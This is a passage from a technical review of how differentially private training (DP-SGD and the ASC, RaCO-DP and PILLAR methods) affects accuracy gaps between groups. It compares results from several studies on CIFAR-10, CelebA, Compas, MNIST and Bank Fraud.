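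Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network reached 93% accuracy, while a private one at ε = 8 reached 81% and had larger gaps in accuracy between classes. They then stopped training an ordinary network early, when its accuracy was about 80%. This network was about as accurate as the private one on cats, the worst class. They infer that the larger gaps between classes come from lower overall accuracy, and that making private models more accurate will shrink them.

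The comparison shows that, when classes are balanced, DP-SGD lowers accuracy on the weakest class no more than stopping training early does at the same overall accuracy. It doesn't show that privacy is harmless. Nobody would deploy the network that stopped early, so someone deciding whether to use DP has to choose between the 93% network and the private 81% one, and for that decision privacy does widen the gap.

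Even this fails when a class is rare enough. When Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat images to a tenth, about 500, the private network at ε = 8 stopped giving "cat" as an answer and recognised none of the cats in the test set, although its overall accuracy was about 75%. When they cut the number of cars to a tenth, ordinary networks did much better on cars than private ones with the same overall accuracy. There was no such difference when they kept half or a quarter of the cars.

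They warn that a gap measured in a single private run may be partly chance. When they trained 50 networks at each ε with different random seeds, the results for individual classes varied so much that it was often unclear which class was worst. Cats and dogs are easy to confuse, and a noisy network may predict "cat" too often in one run and "dog" too often in the next. Averaging the parameters over the course of training removed much of this variation.

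### Tuning

Careful tuning is easier to reproduce than pre-training on millions of images. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested that DP-SGD seems unfair largely because researchers reuse settings, such as the step size and number of epochs, from non-private models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* at ε = 5 on six datasets, using small networks and up to 384 combinations of settings.

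Tuning the private model directly raised its overall accuracy on all six datasets, but the effect on fairness was much less consistent. With the reused settings, privacy had significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four datasets. The table gives overall accuracy for these four, followed by the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Dataset | Groups | No privacy | DP-SGD, reused settings | DP-SGD, tuned |
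|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | women, men | 85.6%, gap 11.3 | 84.9%, gap 12.0 | 85.3%, gap 11.8 |
| Compas (re-arrest) | women, men | 65.3%, gap 4.9 | 54.6%, gap 11.5 | 64.8%, gap 2.7 |
| CelebA (gender) | with and without eyeglasses | 96.1%, gap 5.4 | 93.8%, gap 9.1 | 94.4%, gap 9.3 |
| MNIST (digits) | 2s and rare 8s | 97.8%, gap 8.8 | 89.8%, gap 33.4 | 91.9%, gap 36.3 |

Tuning removed the extra gap only on Compas. On CelebA and MNIST, where one group is much rarer than the other, tuning made the model more accurate but left the gap about as wide as before.

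The Compas results also show that the early phase in the 2022 experiments does not always occur. With reused settings, the private model was hardly better than guessing, yet its accuracy gap was more than twice that of the ordinary model. A useless model can still be unfair, in the sense of being less accurate for one group. For example, a model that always predicts "no re-arrest" is correct for about half of the men and a clear majority of the women, because women in the data were re-arrested less often.

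Demelius and colleagues found no significant change in the accuracy gap between women and men on LSAC with reused settings. LSAC comes from the same survey of law students as the Law School data. In Demelius and colleagues' version, 80% of the students passed the bar exam, so a model that predicts a pass for everyone is 80% accurate. Sanyal and colleagues set their threshold for high accuracy on Law School at 80%, so some of their "accurate" forests may have learned very little. This weakens Sanyal and colleagues' only evidence from outside DP-SGD.

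Whether privacy widens the gap also depends on the measure. On Adult, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, the measure Berrada and colleagues used for X-rays. But the use of AUC can't fully explain their better result, because on CelebA the AUC gap in Demelius and colleagues' experiments rose from 3.3 points without privacy to 7.3 with tuned DP-SGD. Those experiments used networks with only two or three layers and no public pre-training, so they are evidence against tuning as a remedy, but not against pre-training.

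Demelius and colleagues also retested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, this time tuning both private methods. It reduced the accuracy gap to 8.0 points on CelebA and 25.6 on MNIST, which is better than DP-SGD but still well above the gaps without privacy. It didn't significantly reduce the gap on the other four datasets. Each tuning run on private data can also leak a little more about that data, and the reported ε of 5 doesn't include this leakage.

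## Methods built to reduce the cost

Sanyal and colleagues wrote at the end of the 2022 paper that its pessimistic results hold only under certain assumptions about the data, and that some real datasets may allow a better balance. They called for fair and private algorithms closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs where no goal can improve without another getting worse. Sanyal has since helped build the methods PILLAR (2023), which uses public data to make private training more accurate, and ASC (2026), which tries to raise accuracy for whichever group the model serves worst.

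### Weighting and clipping

Many fairness methods aim to raise worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any of a few groups named in advance. They give each group a weight and raise the weights of groups with high loss. This increases the influence of those groups' examples on the model, but DP limits how much influence any one example can have.

The simplest way to combine the two is loss reweighting. It draws a batch from the whole dataset, multiplies each gradient by its group's weight divided by the group's share of the data, and then clips and adds noise as DP-SGD does. Suppose CelebA is divided into blond men, other men, blond women and other women, with equal weights for the four groups. Only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training photographs show blond men, so loss reweighting multiplies each of their gradients by about 29. The clipping bound doesn't change, so clipping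 undoes part of the weighting for any gradient that was originally longer than 1/29 of the bound. A batch of 256 also contains only about two blond men, so what the model learns about this group at each step depends heavily on which photographs are drawn.

### ASC

Max Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Christoph Lampert designed ASC (Adaptively Sampled and Clipped Worst-case Group Optimization) so that it doesn't have to multiply gradients. A group with more weight gets more places in the batch instead. Training goes as follows:

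1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Divide the places in the batch among the groups in proportion to their weights, and fill them with random draws from each group.
3. Compute a gradient for each example and clip it to its group's own bound.
4. Add up the clipped gradients from all groups, add noise once to the sum, divide by the batch size and move the parameters.
5. At regular intervals (once per pass through the data in the experiments), measure each group's loss, add noise to it, and raise the weights of groups whose noisy loss is high.

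ASC sets a separate clipping bound for each group because random sampling protects some groups' privacy more than others'. Someone studying an update can't be sure that a given photograph was in the batch, and the protection is stronger when the photograph is less likely to be sampled. With equal weights, a CelebA batch of 256 has 64 photographs from each group. A given photograph of a blond man has a 4.6% chance of being in the batch, compared with 0.09% for one from the largest group, which has 71,629 photographs. ASC compensates by clipping the blond men's gradients more tightly. It sets each bound as high as it can while keeping the privacy loss per step the same for every group, so a single amount of noise is enough for all of them.

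Tighter clipping offsets some of the benefit of extra places. A rough calculation from ASC's privacy formula suggests that doubling a group's places halves its clipping bound when the noise is large compared with the bound. The group's maximum total influence therefore stays the same, in proportion to its size. Extra places still help because an average over 64 blond men is much steadier than an average over two, and because easy groups, whose gradients are often too short to need clipping, lose places and so have less influence.

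### Results at ε = 1

Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert tested ASC on three datasets. Unbalanced MNIST consists of handwritten digits with few 8s, and each digit is a group. For CelebA, they used the four groups above and trained the network to classify gender. Bank Account Fraud is a tabular dataset of applications to open accounts, grouped by whether the application is fraudulent or honest and whether the applicant is under or over 50. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy, followed by the average over groups.

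| Method | Unbalanced MNIST | CelebA | Bank Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 75.2%, average 86.3% | 64.4%, average 75.9% | 46.3%, average 57.8% |
| Loss reweighting | 62.8%, average 74.7% | 28.3%, average 72.5% | 44.9%, average 56.2% |
| DP-SGD | 20.4%, average 84.8% | 16.7%, average 67.8% | 0.9%, average 50.0% |

ASC has the highest figure in every column. On CelebA, it more than doubles the worst-group accuracy of loss reweighting. On Bank Fraud, its lead over loss reweighting is smaller than the variation between training runs. When the researchers varied ε from 0.1 to 5 on the digits, every method did badly when ε was small, but ASC had the highest worst-group accuracy throughout.

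These are large improvements on DP-SGD, and they add to the evidence that the training algorithm causes much of the harm to groups of moderate size. However, the table has no model trained without privacy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is still lost. For the digits, a rough comparison is available from Esipova and colleagues, who trained the same small network without privacy. It was about nine points more accurate on the rare 8s than ASC is on its worst digit. The ASC experiments don't include their private method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which would have been a natural comparison.

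On Bank Fraud, ASC does worse than a coin flip would on the worst group, although its average is better. DP-SGD gets 0.9% because it labels almost every application honest. Lowering the threshold for calling an application fraudulent might partly fix this without a new training method.

The averages can also mislead because they give every group equal weight. Blond men appear in less than 1% of the CelebA photographs but account for a quarter of the average. A method could therefore raise the average while becoming less accurate for most people. The accuracy discrepancy Γ also can't be calculated from the average.

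### What ASC protects, and for whom

ASC requires a group label for each training example, so it can't be used where nobody has recorded the relevant traits. Its privacy guarantee also doesn't protect group membership, because the proof compares datasets in which one record replaces another from the same group, and it treats the group sizes as public.

In these experiments, ASC's guarantee doesn't cover the label, which matters because the label helps define the groups in all three. On Bank Fraud, the guarantee covers the other details of an application but not whether it counts as fraudulent. On the digits, the label alone defines the group. Ordinary DP-SGD protects the label as well, so the two methods don't offer quite the same protection at the same ε. ASC's guarantee here also doesn't cover the label changes that Lemma 1 relies on.

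The researchers also chose settings such as the step size using validation data without privacy protection, a practice they say would be unacceptable in a real application. They did this for every method, so it doesn't favour ASC over the others.

These results would not contradict the 2022 proofs even if the privacy guarantee covered labels, because the proofs concern thousands of subpopulations with a handful of examples each. The experiments have four to ten groups, the smallest with 474 training examples. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert acknowledge that privacy fundamentally limits how much very small groups can contribute to training, though they did not encounter this limit in their experiments.

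A group of three photographs would reach this limit immediately. By the calculation above, its largest possible influence would be less than 1/400 of the blond men's. ASC would also have trouble detecting that the group needed help. With the CelebA settings and losses capped at 1, the noise in the average loss has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the blond men, but it would be about 47 for a group of three.

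### A theory of worst-group error

Zhou and Bassily (2024) had already studied the same notion of fairness mathematically in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*. They aim to minimize the expected loss of the worst-off group. They assume a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks, and for datasets of fixed size they also assume that all groups are equally large.

Suppose each group has n examples and the model has d parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their first algorithm comes within

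1/√n + √d/(nε)

of the lowest worst-group loss that any model of the same kind could reach. The first term is the cost of limited data, and it is there without privacy too. The second is the cost of DP. When n is large, the privacy term is the smaller of the two, but it grows faster as groups shrink and overtakes the data term at around n = d/ε². For a model with 40 parameters, that is roughly 40 examples per group at ε = 1 and 4,000 at ε = 0.1.

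Zhou and Bassily also prove a lower bound of the same form for datasets of fixed size, so no private algorithm can do much better on every problem of this kind. The bound supports the idea behind the 2022 paper more directly than the paper's Theorem 2 does, because it includes error caused by privacy itself, separate from the effect of missing data.

Their paper contains no experiments, but Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert adapted one of its algorithms. At each step, the algorithm picks one group with probability equal to the group's weight and draws the whole batch from that group. At ε = 1, the adapted version had a worst-group accuracy of 1.3% on the digits, 4.6% on CelebA and 39.9% on Bank Fraud.

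Real groups differ in size, and the privacy accounting has to assume that the smallest one is picked every time. A batch of 256 is 18% of CelebA's blond men, so the noise has to be 570 times the clipping bound, compared with about 5 times for DP-SGD. Making the batch proportional to the size of the chosen group removes this problem and raises the CelebA figure to 34.0%, but the figure for the digits is only 7.5%. Every update still comes from one group, so successive updates can move the model in different directions. ASC draws from all groups at every step, and on the digits its updates varied about 100 times less.

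### Equal rates instead of equal accuracy

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of fairness with RaCO-DP, a method that limits differences between groups in how often a model makes a given prediction. The main example is demographic parity, under which a hiring model would select the same share of applicants from each group. The method can also limit the false negative rate, which is the share of true cases a model misses, or enforce equalized odds, which compares error rates across groups.

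Such a rate depends on many people, so it doesn't split naturally into one gradient per person for DP-SGD to clip. At each step, RaCO-DP counts the model's predictions in the batch by group and label and adds noise to the counts. It uses the noisy counts to estimate how far the model is from meeting each limit, and it raises the penalty on any limit that the model breaks. The noisy counts also provide the group totals needed to divide the penalty among individual examples, so the method can clip each example's gradient as usual. The person training the model sets the largest acceptable gap directly. Unlike ASC's guarantee, RaCO-DP's is meant to cover the whole record, including the sensitive attribute.

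On CelebA at ε = 1, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 95% accuracy for the non-private model. On employment data, the method enforced demographic parity across 18 groups at once. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between privacy and fairness "may be less significant than previously believed".

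That conclusion doesn't extend to the 2022 claim, because a model can select equal shares of every group and still choose the wrong people in one of them. The limit on false negatives is closer to Sanyal's concern because it deals with errors, but the CelebA and 18-group results are for demographic parity.

Small groups cause difficulty here as well, since the convergence guarantee for RaCO-DP weakens as the smallest group shrinks. Clipping can also keep the method from meeting a fairness constraint, even without noise. When Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on census data, the noiseless method could not reach it at clipping bounds below 12.5.

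### PILLAR

In *PILLAR*, Pinto, Hu and colleagues (2023), including Sanyal and Yang, try to reduce the overall loss of accuracy from privacy, without setting a fairness target. They assume that some unlabelled examples are public, for instance because certain patients have agreed to share their scans. DP then covers only the private, labelled examples. They call this semi-private learning.

PILLAR starts with a network, pre-trained on public ImageNet photographs, that turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. It applies principal component analysis to the lists for the public examples to find the directions in which they vary most. It keeps only the top few directions, often 40, describes the private examples by their positions along them, and trains a linear classifier on those positions with DP-SGD.

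Reducing the number of dimensions helps because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the clipping bound on each gradient stays fixed. Going from 2,048 dimensions to 40 makes the noise vector about seven times shorter. In the theory, the number of private examples needed also grows with the square root of the number of dimensions kept, rather than of the original number.

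The gains were large for some datasets at ε = 0.1, a much stricter level than in most of the experiments on fairness.

| Dataset | All 2,048 dimensions | PILLAR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 81.2% |
| Flower-16 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 65% | 83% |
| DermNet (skin conditions) | 14% | 19% |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 75% | 77.5% |

PILLAR needs little public data. On CIFAR-10, using 1% of the dataset as public examples instead of 10% lowered accuracy only from 81.2% to 79.9%. In training without differential privacy, reducing the dimensions did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

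These figures are all overall accuracies. Pinto and colleagues did not measure accuracy on subgroups, and they cite the 2022 paper when they say that it "remains to explore" whether semi-private learning reduces disparities. Their theory doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that a single linear rule labels every example correctly with a margin, so what a learner learns from common examples also applies to rare ones. The 2022 proofs use independent labels, which prevent learning about rare examples from common ones.

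PILLAR could help or hurt rare subgroups. Less noise should help them, but principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the public data as a whole vary most, and a feature that matters only for a rare subgroup adds little to that variation. PILLAR might therefore discard a feature that a classifier needs to classify the subgroup correctly.
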